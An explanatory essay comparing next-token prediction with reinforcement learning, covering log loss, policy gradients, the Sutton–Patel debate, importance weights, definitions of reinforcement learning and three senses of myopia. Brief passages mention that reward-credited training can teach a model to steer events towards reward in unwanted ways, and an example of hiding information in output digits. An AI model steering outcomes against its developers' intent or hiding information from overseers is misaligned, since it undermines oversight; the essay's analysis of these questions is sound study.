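# Does next-token prediction count as reinforcement learning? Lookahead, value functions and backpropagation through time compared

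## Next-token prediction and reinforcement learning in outline

Next-token prediction is a method of training language models, which are neural networks. The network takes in the beginning of an existing document and outputs a probability for each possible next token (piece of text). An optimiser then adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that really came next. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error. It acts and receives a numerical reward, and an update makes well-rewarded actions more likely. Developers of large language models generally use both methods, starting with prediction. Some researchers, including Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *Diversity or Precision?*, interpret ordinary prediction as reinforcement learning with episodes one token long, while others hold that the two differ in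 kind.

### Predicting text

A token is the unit of text that a model handles: a common word, a fragment of a rarer one, a punctuation mark. The full set of tokens is the vocabulary, which usually has between 32,000 and 128,000 members, by the figures in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). A model does not produce the probability of a whole document in one go. It relies on the chain rule, an identity from probability theory that splits the probability of a text x₁ x₂ … xₙ into one factor per token:

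p(x₁ x₂ … xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁ x₂) · … · p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given", and the tokens to the right of it are the prefix. The rule is exact, so a model that got every factor right would also get the probability of every document right, and would capture any connection between the first page and the last.

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate a single factor with the prefix "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of four words. The network outputs a score for each word: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, giving probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

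Training usually measures how bad those probabilities were with log loss, also known as cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that occurred. If the document continues with "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If it continues with "that", the loss is about 2.5 nats. The loss is zero when the model gives the right token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. The loss doesn't depend on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong tokens, but reducing the loss still lowers their total probability, because all the probabilities must add up to 1.

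The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, so the losses at all the positions in a document add up to minus the log-probability of the document. Averaged over many documents, this total is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* that the expected loss equals the KL divergence, a standard measure of mismatch between two distributions, plus the randomness of the text itself, which the model cannot change. Backpropagation works backwards through the network to compute how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. The optimiser then moves all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

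This procedure uses teacher forcing, which matters a good deal for the comparison with reinforcement learning. Whatever the model predicts at one position, training supplies the true token before moving to the next, so the model never trains on its own earlier outputs. *Looking beyond the next token* (Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) traces the technique to a 1989 paper by Williams and Zipser and attributes its popularity to two advantages. An early mistake cannot spoil later steps, and the hardware can process every position at the same time because the whole text is available from the start.

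To generate text, the program draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the prefix, and runs the model again, repeating until it draws a special token that marks the end. Users can divide the scores by a number called the temperature, and a value below 1 makes the most probable token more likely to be drawn. In the four-word example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59. Han and Hu (2026) point out in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that sampling must proceed one token at a time, whereas scoring existing text takes a single pass through the network. During generation, the prefix also contains the model's own choices, including bad ones, which teacher forcing never exposed it to. Thankaraj and colleagues list this mismatch among the weaknesses of the method because one error can lead to others.

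### Learning from reward

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces reinforcement learning with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The state is the current situation, here the room temperature. The action is what the system does in that state, here turning the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and the transition is the change in room temperature that follows. At first the policy switches the heater more or less at random. Over many episodes, or complete runs from a starting state to an end, the policy comes to turn the heater on when the room is cold and off when the room is warm.

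Switching the heater on at 60°F earns no reward until the room has warmed up, so a method that scored each action by its immediate reward would not favor it. Reinforcement learning instead scores an action by its return, the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the episode. The horizon is the number of later steps that count. Designers can shorten it smoothly with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward k steps away by γᵏ. The return includes every later reward in full when γ is 1 and only the immediate reward when γ is 0.

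Policy gradient methods turn this into an update rule. In the simplest of them, REINFORCE, which Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models*, present as the most basic method of the family, the system plays out an episode and then moves its parameters in the direction

Σₜ Gₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the policy gave the action it took at step t, Gₜ is the return from that step on, and ∇ log π is the direction of parameter change that raises the log-probability of that action fastest. The update makes actions that preceded a high return more likely, in proportion to the return. The estimate is noisy because a poor action can by luck precede a high return. Practitioners reduce the noise by subtracting a baseline from the return, such as the average score of other attempts at the same task or the output of a value function,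 which estimates the expected return from a given situation.

Text generation fits this scheme fairly naturally. In Han and Hu's version, the state is the prompt plus all the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the transition deterministically appends that token to the text. The episode ends with the end-of-text token, when the model receives a single reward for the whole response. A language model's softmax output gives a probability for each action in each state, so the model is already a policy. Training on outputs sampled from the current model is called on-policy. Real systems only approximate this, because the sampling software and the training software compute slightly different probabilities, and the samples often come from a copy of the model that is a few updates old.

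Lambert describes another way to set up the same problem, in which the prompt is the state, the complete response is one action, and the episode has a single step. With one reward at the end and no discounting, the number of steps is a matter of convention, because both versions give the same REINFORCE update. Every token in the response has the same return, and the token log-probabilities add up to the log-probability of the response.

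Three older labels also come up in the debate. Supervised learning fits a system to inputs paired with correct outputs. Self-supervised learning does the same but takes the correct outputs from the data, as when the next word in a document is the correct output for the words before it. Imitation learning trains a policy to copy a demonstrator's recorded actions. Next-token prediction fits all three labels if the people who wrote the training text count as demonstrators, so the labels alone do little to settle whether it is also reinforcement learning.

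### The order of training in 2026

Training starts with pretraining, which is next-token prediction on a very large and varied collection of text. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes pretraining a model, initialized with parts of its predecessor's parameters, on about 12 trillion tokens: 10 trillion from a broad mixture, 1 trillion from a more strictly filtered portion of that mixture, and 0.9 trillion to extend the length of text the model can handle. Many developers now count prediction on curated text as a separate stage, called midtraining, between pretraining and later training.

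The result is a base model, which continues the text it is given. Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplied George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar of 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had also gone through the later training stages, answered in two sentences and stopped.

The next stage is fine-tuning on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good responses. It is also called instruction tuning or supervised fine-tuning. The loss is still log loss, usually computed only on the response tokens. The method therefore changes after this stage rather than after pretraining. Song and colleagues describe pretraining, midtraining and fine-tuning as one objective applied to different data.

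Reinforcement learning is the last stage, and its reward can come from various sources. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often check the answer directly, and using the result as the reward is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. This method became popular with DeepSeek's R1, whose reinforcement learning took 147,000 hours of processor time, about 5% of the 2.8 million used to pretrain the underlying model. Lambert reports that the computing power used for this stage has grown dramatically since.

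This order is more a convention than a necessity. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model with one billion parameters on 50 billion tokens and applied reinforcement learning to copies saved along the way. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems from about 2% to about 18%, although some runs from such early copies didn't improve at all. Fine-tuning on written solutions lowered scores on six benchmarks outside mathematics by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, while reinforcement learning left those scores about the same. This is some evidence that the training method affects what a model can do afterwards, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the objective, because reinforcement learning also replaced the written solutions with the model's own attempts. Song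 and colleagues go further and mix the stages, treating suitable forms of reinforcement learning as prediction of the model's own successful outputs.

### A language with three documents

The comparison is easier to compute for a very small language in which every document has two tokens. The first token is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. The second is A or B with equal probability if the first was A, and always B otherwise. The chain rule gives the probability of each document, and the last column shows the log loss of a model that has learned the language perfectly.

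| Document | First token | Second token | Probability | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.20 |
| AB | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.20 |
| BB | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.92 |

Weighting each loss by the probability of its document gives an expected loss of 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.4 × 0.92, or about 1.09 nats. No model can have a lower expected loss on this language. The first token contributes about 0.67 nats and the second about 0.42, all of it from documents that begin with A, because the second token is certain after a B. A model that gave both tokens equal probability everywhere would have an expected loss of about 1.39 nats.

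If each document is an episode, a checker could give a reward of 1 when the document ends in B and 0 when it ends in A. A policy that matches the language's probabilities would then get an average reward of 0.7. A policy that always writes B second would get 1, whatever it writes first, and reinforcement learning pushes towards such policies. The log loss of such a policy would be infinite, because it gives AA a probability of zero and AA makes up three documents in ten. This contrast depends on the choice of reward, and treating each token as an episode requires a different reward.

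Next-token prediction and reinforcement learning can differ in horizon, value estimates and the path of the gradient. Horizon concerns whether either method credits a first token B for making the second token certain. A value estimate is a number such as the 0.5 chance of reward that remains after a first token A under the matching policy. Some reinforcement learning methods learn these estimates explicitly, while a predictor has no separate output for them, though its probabilities may imply them. Backpropagation can carry an error at the second token back to computations the network made at the first, which is distinct from a sampled token's effect on the text that follows.

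These differences could affect how a trained model behaves. A method that credits outputs for their later effects can teach a model to steer events towards reward, sometimes in ways its developers did not want. Training that only scores predictions against existing text may not create pressure to steer events, or may create it indirectly, through computations that prepare for later tokens or through imitation of writers who had their own goals.

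## The argument that each predicted token is a one-step episode

The argument that next-token prediction is reinforcement learning has four premises. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token given a prefix, so it is already a policy. Training scores each prediction higher the more probability the model gave to the token that came next. The optimiser changes the parameters to raise that score. The score at each position depends only on the prefix, the prediction and the true next token, so an episode can end as soon as that token appears. If reinforcement learning means changing a policy to raise its score, then next-token prediction is reinforcement learning with a horizon of one.

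The premises are fairly hard to dispute, but they don't specify whether the action is a single token drawn from the model's probabilities or the whole set of probabilities, and the reward differs between the two. The last step of the argument relies on a definition of reinforcement learning that may be broad enough to cover any training that minimises a loss.

### Sutton and Patel

In a September 2025 interview with Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared a model early in training, which predicts one token and is then shown another, to a child who tries to say a word and gets it wrong. He said in passing that this is in some sense "very short-horizon RL".

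Sutton replied that the model learns from training data, not from experience. Sutton defines experience as a continuing stream of sensations, actions and rewards, in which a learner acts, sees what happens and adjusts. A training text instead records what a person did in some situation and implies that the model should do the same. Nobody supplies such a record once the model is in use. Patel objected that school looks a lot like training data. Sutton took back the word "never" but called formal schooling an exception and a poor basis for a theory of learning.

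Patel and Sutton had already disagreed about what a next token is. Patel described next-token prediction as making a forecast and then updating on the surprise. Sutton said the next token is what the model should say, not what the world will do in response. Patel then proposed that predicting well is itself a goal. Sutton answered, "Tokens come at you, and if you predict them, you don't influence them," and Patel agreed that predicting well was not a goal about the external world.

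Patel put the claim more firmly that October, in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*: "Imitation learning is just short horizon RL. The episode is a token long." The model guesses the next token and receives a reward based on how well it predicted the true one. Patel anticipates and accepts the objection that the true token only shows what some person was likely to write, but thinks it more useful to ask whether imitating people helps a model learn from ground truth later. Reinforcement learning has produced models that perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Patel doubts it could have done so without starting from a model of human text.

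That is a good argument for using imitation to prepare for reinforcement learning, but it would hold just as well if the two methods differed in kind. Patel repeats a comparison of human text to fossil fuels, which an economy had to burn before it could build solar panels, but fossil fuels and solar power are still different sources of energy.

The better argument on Patel's side is that Sutton's distinctions look like matters of degree. Both methods adjust a policy after feedback, and they differ in how long the episode lasts and where the feedback comes from. Text also provides a kind of ground truth about text, since a forecast of the next token can be wrong. Sutton's best reply is that forecasting and acting are separate jobs. The model forecasts the next token during training but produces it as an action in use. Feedback on a forecast shows whether it was accurate, not whether writing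 that token would achieve anything. In the interview Sutton lists prediction and trial-and-error control as two separate basic processes in animal learning, so one can accept everything Patel says about surprise and still classify next-token prediction as prediction. Patel's follow-up also concedes part of this. Asked whether training specifically teaches language models how their actions will affect the world, Patel answers no.

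### The identity behind the claim

Neither of them gives the mathematics, which is short. Take the policy gradient from REINFORCE and let the episode last for one token. The model draws a token a with probability π(a), given some prefix, and receives a reward r(a). The average update over many draws is

Σₐ π(a) · r(a) · ∇ log π(a)

Suppose the text continues with the token x. Let the reward be 1/π(x) when the model draws x, and 0 when it draws anything else. Then every term in the sum is zero except the one for x. In that term, π(x) cancels 1/π(x), leaving ∇ log π(x), which is the direction in which log loss moves the parameters.

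*Diversity or Precision?*, by Haoyuan Wu and colleagues, derives this for single tokens by starting from the policy gradient for a whole document and cutting the episode to one step. *On the Generalization of SFT* (supervised fine-tuning), by a different group, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), derives it for whole responses. The factor 1/π(x) is an importance weight, a standard correction used here because the samples come from the model but the average should be over the text. The general idea is older than either paper. *Connecting the Dots Between MLE and RL for Sequence Prediction* (2018) recovers log-loss training from a policy optimisation framework by giving a reward of 1 to an exact match and minus infinity to everything else.

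Suppose the model gives the observed token a probability of 0.25. Log loss pushes that token's logit, its score before the softmax, up by 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. A match reward, which is 1 for the right token and 0 for any other, pushes the logit up by an average of only 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, because the model draws the right token one time in four. The push from log loss is larger by a factor of 1/0.25 = 4.

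| Probability of the observed token | Push from log loss | Average push from match reward | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 1.1 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.1875 | 4 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 100 |

Log loss changes the model most when the model gave the observed token a low probability. The match reward has almost no effect in those cases, because the model rarely samples that token.

Yongliang Wu and colleagues regard the factor as a defect of supervised fine-tuning, arguing that it becomes excessively large for improbable tokens, which makes training unstable and encourages the model to memorise rare examples. Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026) reach the same diagnosis in *GFT* and call the problem gradient explosion. This diagnosis calls for some caution, because the push that log loss gives to a logit never exceeds 1, however improbable the token, as the second column of the table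 shows. The factor would make updates swing wildly if a trainer drew tokens and updated only on a match. For a token with a probability of 0.01, about 99 draws in 100 would produce no update, and the remaining one would produce a push of 99. Ordinary training instead computes the average update directly from the text, without drawing tokens.

The identity also holds for a whole document, with the factor 1/π(document), so it doesn't fix the length of the episode. The same parameter update can count as a hundred episodes of one token or as one episode of a hundred tokens. The one-token version is convenient because the prefix from the corpus serves as the initial state. The model only has to draw the next token, so the imagined sampling is on-policy. In the document version, the model would have to write the entire text itself. If it gave each of a hundred tokens a probability of 0.5, it would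 match the document about once in 10³⁰ attempts.

### Matching and maximising

The factor also changes where training ends up. In the language with three documents, the first token is A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. Let q be the probability that the model gives to A. The expected match reward is

0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

which is highest when q is 1. A model that always says A earns 0.6 on average, and a model that copies the language's proportions earns 0.52. The expected log loss, −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q), is lowest when q is 0.6. So log loss settles at the true probabilities, whereas the match reward keeps pushing until the model says nothing but A.

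The reward version of log loss reaches 0.6 because each token's expected reward falls as the model outputs it more often. With the factor included, the expected reward is 0.6/q for outputting A and 0.4/(1 − q) for outputting B. When q is 0.6, both are 1 and the expected update is zero. When q is 0.8, the expected reward is 0.75 for A and 2 for B, so the update moves probability back to B. Rewards in reinforcement learning don't usually depend on the model's own probabilities in this way. A chess program, for example, earns the same reward for a win however often it plays the winning move.

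The model draws x with probability π(x) and then receives 1/π(x), so any model that gives x some probability has an average reward of exactly 1, however well it predicts. *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022) shows that when a reward depends on the model's parameters, the gradient of the expected reward has two terms, one from the change in the policy and one from the change in the reward. The second is zero in standard reinforcement learning, where the reward doesn't depend on the parameters. With a reward of 1/π(x), the two terms cancel. Haoyuan Wu and colleagues get log loss by putting a stop-gradient around the reward, which removes the second term by treating the reward as a constant when computing derivatives. This makes the reinforcement learning update the same as the next-token prediction update, but it doesn't give a fixed reward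 that next-token prediction maximises.

Experiments that alter the factor confirm that log loss is not equivalent to a match reward. Yongliang Wu and colleagues cancelled the factor by multiplying the log loss on each token by the model's own probability for that token, again treated as a constant, a method they call dynamic fine-tuning. Its update at each token equals the average update from the plain match reward. They fine-tuned five models on 100,000 worked solutions to mathematics problems. Dynamic fine-tuning raised the average score of one small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on five benchmarks from 15.9 to 31.6, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 18.0. On one set of olympiad problems, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the same model's score from 15.9 to 12.6, while dynamic fine-tuning raised it to 27.1.

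Cancelling it doesn't always help. In *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) found similar gains in mathematics but not in medicine. After training on 10,000 medical exam questions, the average accuracy of LLaMA-2-7B rose from 31.4% to 33.4% with ordinary fine-tuning and fell to 29.2% with dynamic fine-tuning. With 100,000 questions, dynamic fine-tuning did better, reaching 38.1% against 35.7%. They argue that the altered loss favours examples the model already finds likely, so training concentrates on a shrinking part of the data. This resembles the drift towards always saying A. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original model raised accuracy in the smaller experiment to 42.0%.

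Haoyuan Wu and colleagues changed the reward during pretraining on 500 billion tokens, raising the reward for the observed token above 1/π(x) in some settings and lowering it in others. Average prediction quality ended up about the same, but the larger reward produced more concentrated probabilities, and those models did better in later reinforcement learning on mathematics than models with more spread-out probabilities. The reinforcement learning view can therefore lead to useful new losses even if the original loss was not reinforcement learning. Yongliang Wu's group describe their own version of the identity as solely a theoretical lens.

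*A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as fitting a model to a target distribution, as log loss does. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the target is the model's own current distribution restricted to its successful outputs. In the small language, if a model starts at q = 0.6 and is repeatedly fitted to its own correct guesses, its probability of A rises from 0.60 to 0.69, 0.77 and 0.84, and continues towards 1. Each round starts from a model that already guesses A more often, so A makes up more of the correct guesses. In next-token prediction the target is fixed, because the text remains 60% A whatever the model has learned.

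### Rewarding the whole distribution

Treating the entire set of probabilities as the action removes the strange reward. The reward is then the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the observed token, and the rule for computing it never changes. This reward is minus the log loss, so raising the expected reward is the same as lowering the expected loss. In the small language, the best action assigns 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B. Similarly, a weather forecaster paid according to the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual weather would earn the most, on average, by announcing the true chances.

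This version needs no sampling or exploration. A reinforcement learning system has to try actions to find out what reward they bring. Here the trainer knows the scoring rule, so once the next token is known, the trainer can calculate the reward for any set of probabilities the model could have output. Differentiating the rule shows which small change would increase the reward fastest.

Only the reward-change term of the two-part gradient remains, because the model didn't sample anything and so there is no policy-gradient term. Calling next-token prediction reinforcement learning therefore requires choosing what counts as the action. If the action is a token, the update is a policy gradient, but the reward function changes with the model. If it is a distribution, the reward function stays fixed, but the update just differentiates a known function, as in any supervised learning.

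### Imitation as a lower bound

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, connect supervised fine-tuning to reinforcement learning through an inequality. In their setup, a reference source, such as a group of people or another model, produces outputs, and a new model trains with log loss on only the successful ones. Reinforcement learning would try to raise J, the probability that the new model's own output succeeds. Qin and Springenberg show that training on the filtered outputs raises a lower bound on J.

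Zhu and colleagues spell out the assumptions. The reward must be 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the reference source must be able to produce anything that the model can produce. The proof uses the fact that u ≥ 1 + ln u for any positive number u. Let u be the model's probability for an output divided by the reference source's probability for it, and let c be the share of the reference outputs that succeed. Then

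J ≥ c · (1 + the average of ln u over the successful reference outputs)

The reference probabilities and c are fixed, so training can raise the right-hand side only by raising the average log-probability of the successful outputs, which is the same as lowering log loss on the filtered data. Zhu and colleagues leave out the fixed terms. This doesn't affect training, but it makes the inequality trivially true, since the right-hand side is then at most zero and J is at least zero.

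Suppose the three-document language is the reference source and a document succeeds if it ends in B. Then c is 0.7, and for a model that has learned the language perfectly, both sides of the inequality equal 0.7. Filtering for success leaves AB and BB in a ratio of 3 to 4. A model that learns this filtered data perfectly always succeeds, so J is 1, and the bound is 0.7 × (1 + ln(1/0.7)), or about 0.95. A model that always writes AB succeeds just as often, but its bound is minus infinity because it gives BB a probability of zero. Reinforcement learning on this reward doesn't favor either model, since both always succeed, while log loss on the filtered data is lowest for the model that matches the 3 to 4 ratio.

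The bound is therefore tight when the model is close to the reference source and can become very loose as they move apart, as *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) also notes. Qin and Springenberg tighten it by giving more weight to preferred examples, and they describe the resulting method as behaving closer to reinforcement learning. This claim is more modest than their title, since it implies that ordinary fine-tuning behaves less like reinforcement learning.

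The result is also less informative about pretraining than about fine-tuning, because the reward enters through the filter. If every document in the corpus counts as a success, then c is 1, and any model that produces only documents the reference source could have produced has a J of 1. Reinforcement learning then has nothing left to improve, but the model could still learn a great deal from log loss about which documents are common. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes ordinary fine-tuning in similar terms, as the special case in which every reward is +1 and the data come from a fixed source that doesn't depend on the model. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) adds that the baseline is in effect zero, so a demonstration the model could already have produced gets the same weight as one far beyond its ability. Developers do filter pretraining text for quality, which restores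 a little of the reward, but this signal is coarse and is applied before training starts.

### Which definition of reinforcement learning?

The essay *Reinforcement learning and linguistic convention* takes the broad view. It starts from Sutton and Andrew Barto's informal definition of reinforcement learning as learning how to map situations to actions "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". It then counts internal steps, such as forming a representation, as actions, and treats supervised learning as an important special case. The essay notes that this category is much broader than what people normally mean by "reinforcement learning".

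The broad definition excludes little, if any, supervised learning. Barto and Dietterich point out in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning* that anyone can convert a supervised task into a reinforcement learning task by treating smaller losses as larger rewards. Fitting a straight line to points or training a spam filter would then qualify. Next-token prediction is also reinforcement learning in this sense, but calling it that does not distinguish a language model from a spam filter.

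Barto and Dietterich see no reason to convert supervised learning into reinforcement learning, because this makes the problem harder. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would need about 32,000 guesses on average to hit the observed token, which the text could have supplied directly. They also argue that the reverse conversion doesn't work in general. Supervised learning tries to reproduce the right output for every input, whereas reinforcement learning looks for the action that earns the most reward, and no one can provide examples of that action before it has been found.

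Under a narrower definition, reinforcement learning requires evaluative feedback, which scores what the system did, rather than instructive feedback, which gives the right answer whatever the system did. Barto and Dietterich use the example of someone walking around with a mobile phone, looking for a good signal. The signal bars show how good the current spot is, but not where to go next. In the supervised version, somebody tells the caller where reception is best. Next-token prediction is like the supervised version because the text supplies the right token regardless of the model's guess. Rewriting the loss as a reward for matching the text doesn't change this, because the trainer needs the right token to compute the reward and can use it to work out the reward for every other guess.

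This definition allows one-step episodes. In a contextual bandit, a system sees a situation, chooses one action and receives a reward before an unrelated situation follows. A typical example is a website that picks one advertisement for each visitor. Reinforcement learning textbooks normally cover such problems, so Patel's short horizon isn't what disqualifies next-token prediction. The difference from next-token prediction is that the website learns only whether the visitor clicked the advertisement it showed, not whether they would have clicked a different one.

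Other definitions centre on trial and error. Barto and Dietterich argue that it is needed because an action is best only in comparison with the alternatives. Someone looking for a name in a telephone directory can stop on finding it, but someone looking for the best of several options has to examine the worse ones too. In pretraining, the observed token is like the name in the directory. Barto and Dietterich add that trials don't have to be random, so the absence of random sampling doesn't by itself rule out reinforcement learning. The more important difference is that pretraining leaves nothing to discover by trying. Methods that have the model write out a thought before it predicts are harder to classify, since the text doesn't supply the right thought.

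The strictest definition requires actions to affect what the system encounters next. Psychologists draw a similar line between instrumental conditioning, where an animal's behaviour influences later events, and classical conditioning, where the bell and the food arrive whatever the dog does. Barto and Dietterich connect reinforcement learning with the instrumental kind. Next-token prediction looks more like the classical kind. Its training is consequence-blind because, as Sutton complained, the next token in the document arrives whatever the model predicted. If the requirement covers later situations and not just the reward, it also rules out contextual bandits, which seems too strict for a definition of the whole field. Still, it is the requirement most relevant to whether training can teach a model to steer events.

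These definitions and the mathematics suggest five tests. Reinforcement learning on a model's own answers to mathematics problems, with a reward from an automatic checker, passes all five.

1. Does training change the model so as to raise a numerical score? Next-token prediction passes, along with everything else that minimises a loss.
2. Does the feedback leave open how well other outputs would have scored? Next-token prediction fails, because the observed token fixes the score of every alternative.
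3. Does the model learn from outputs that it produced itself? Teacher forcing fails. Log-loss training on the model's own filtered outputs passes.
4. Is the reward for an output independent of how probable the model made it, so that the best policy concentrates on the highest-scoring outputs? A plain match reward passes. Log loss fails when the action is a token, since it settles on the proportions in the text.
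5. Can an output change later inputs or rewards, and does training give it credit for doing so? An episode of one token fails by construction.

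## Horizon: whether an output changes what comes next

The horizon of a training method is the number of steps whose rewards count towards the score of an action, including the step at which the system acts. With a horizon of H, the score of an action at step t is

r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(t+H−1)

With a horizon of one, only the immediate reward counts. A longer horizon matters only if an action can change later rewards, as a thermostat's actions can.

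In next-token prediction with teacher forcing, the model's output at one position doesn't change what comes next. The model receives the true fifth token before it predicts the sixth, whatever probabilities it gave for the fifth. The loss on a document is a sum over all its tokens, but those probabilities enter only the fifth token's term. Counting the later losses in the score of the fifth prediction would add a number that this prediction can't change, so the best prediction is the same whether an episode lasts for one token or the whole document.

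### Three meanings of "myopic"

Researchers often call next-token prediction myopic, or short-sighted, but they don't all mean the same thing. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (janus, 2023), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, separates three meanings. According to its closing note, the ideas came from a human and GPT-4 wrote most of the text.

Cognitive myopia means not thinking about the future at all. Pretraining doesn't encourage this, since thinking ahead can improve the next prediction. If the text is a record of a chess game, a model that works out how the opponent could reply will predict a strong player's next move more accurately, even though the prediction is scored only on that move.

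Value myopia means that only the accuracy of the next prediction counts. According to janus, pretraining isn't myopic in this sense either. In a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, later positions reuse results computed at earlier ones, and training adjusts the earlier computations to improve later predictions too. So janus concludes that a model will give up some accuracy on the next token to predict later ones more accurately. In the comments, David Krueger asked whether a model with infinite capacity would do this. Caspar Oesterheld answered that it wouldn't, and that the trade-off appears only when limited computations have to be used for several predictions at once.

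The three-document language can show such a trade-off. Suppose a model correctly predicts that B always follows B, but must use a single number, q, for both the probability that the first token is A and the probability that A follows A. The true probabilities are 0.6 and 0.5. The total loss is lowest when q is about 0.56, so the model predicts the first token slightly worse than it could in order to predict the second one better. This trade-off is not a preference for documents that are easy to predict. If A followed A nine times in ten, the best q would be about 0.71, which lowers the predicted probability of starting with B even though a first B makes the second token certain.

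This trade-off applies only to shared computations. A part of the model that serves a single prediction is still value-myopic. Oesterheld illustrates this with Fibonacci numbers, each the sum of the two before it. One part of a model reads a number x and predicts the x-th Fibonacci number. Another part, too small to do the full calculation, predicts the one after that. For x = 10, the answers are 55 and 89. The larger part could help by writing 55.0000000000034, which hides the preceding Fibonacci number, 34, in the decimals, so the smaller part would only have to add the two numbers. Training doesn't teach this trick, because the smaller part receives the true 55 instead of the larger part's output. Even if it did receive that output, its loss wouldn't adjust the larger part. The extra digits make the larger part's prediction less accurate, so training removes them. The model can pass useful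 information forward through its internal computations, but training doesn't reward putting it in the outputs.

Consequence-blindness means choosing outputs without regard to their effects on the future. Pretraining is consequence-blind because the text already exists and the model's outputs can't change it. In Oesterheld's example, a model predicts two values in turn. If the first value is 0, the second is always 0, but if the first is 1, the second is hard to predict. Training doesn't push the model to predict 0 more often for the first value, because the model predicts the second value from the true first value, not from its own guess.

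All this concerns what training encourages, and a trained model could still behave differently. In their post, janus notes that a myopic training goal doesn't guarantee a myopic model, and that even a model that predicts human text without regard to the consequences of its predictions will predict power-seeking by the characters it simulates.

### The best prediction at each token

With enough capacity and data, a predictor loses nothing by being consequence-blind. The reason is an identity that Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026) use in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*. Let P be the true distribution of documents and Q the model's. Then

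KL(P ‖ Q) = Σₜ E[ KL( P(next token | prefix) ‖ Q(next token | prefix) ) ]

where E is an average over the prefixes of length t − 1 that occur in true documents. Each divergence on the right is zero when the model gives the true probabilities for that prefix, and positive otherwise. The prefixes come from the text, so changing the prediction for one prefix doesn't alter how often any other prefix occurs. A model with enough capacity can minimise every term separately, and the result is also the best model of whole documents.

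Suppose a predictor of the small language raised its probability for an initial B from 0.4 to 0.6 as a way to avoid uncertain second tokens. Its expected loss on the first token would rise from 0.67 to 0.75 nats. Its expected loss on the second token would stay at 0.42, because six documents in ten would still begin with A and the predictor would still have to predict the next token. The total would rise from 1.09 to 1.17.

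Maximising a reward doesn't split up in this way. Suppose an agent writes documents, and its reward for each token is the logarithm of that token's probability in the language, given the tokens before it. This reverses the roles in log loss, which scores the model's probabilities on tokens drawn from the language. With a horizon of one, the agent compares ln 0.6 = −0.51 for A with ln 0.4 = −0.92 for B, and writes A. With a horizon of two, it compares −0.92 for BB with −1.20 for AA or AB, and writes BB, because B is certain to follow B and this makes up for the lower first reward.

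| Writer | First token | Second token | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon one: A, then A or B | −0.51 | −0.69 | −1.20 |
| Horizon two: B, then B | −0.92 | 0 | −0.92 |
| Samples from the language (average) | −0.67 | −0.42 | −1.09 |

The agent with a horizon of one ends up with less reward than a writer who samples from the language without maximising anything. As predictors, both agents would have infinite log loss, because each gives zero probability to a first token that the language often uses. A predictor trained with log loss keeps the first-token probabilities at 0.6 and 0.4.

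The agent that writes BB is choosing text that makes later text easier to predict. Pretraining gives a model no incentive to do this, because the training document continues the same way however much probability the model gives to an easy continuation. The model still has to predict the same hard tokens. People sometimes expect pretrained models to do so because training lowers their prediction errors over whole documents, and janus calls this one of the most common confusions about the subject.

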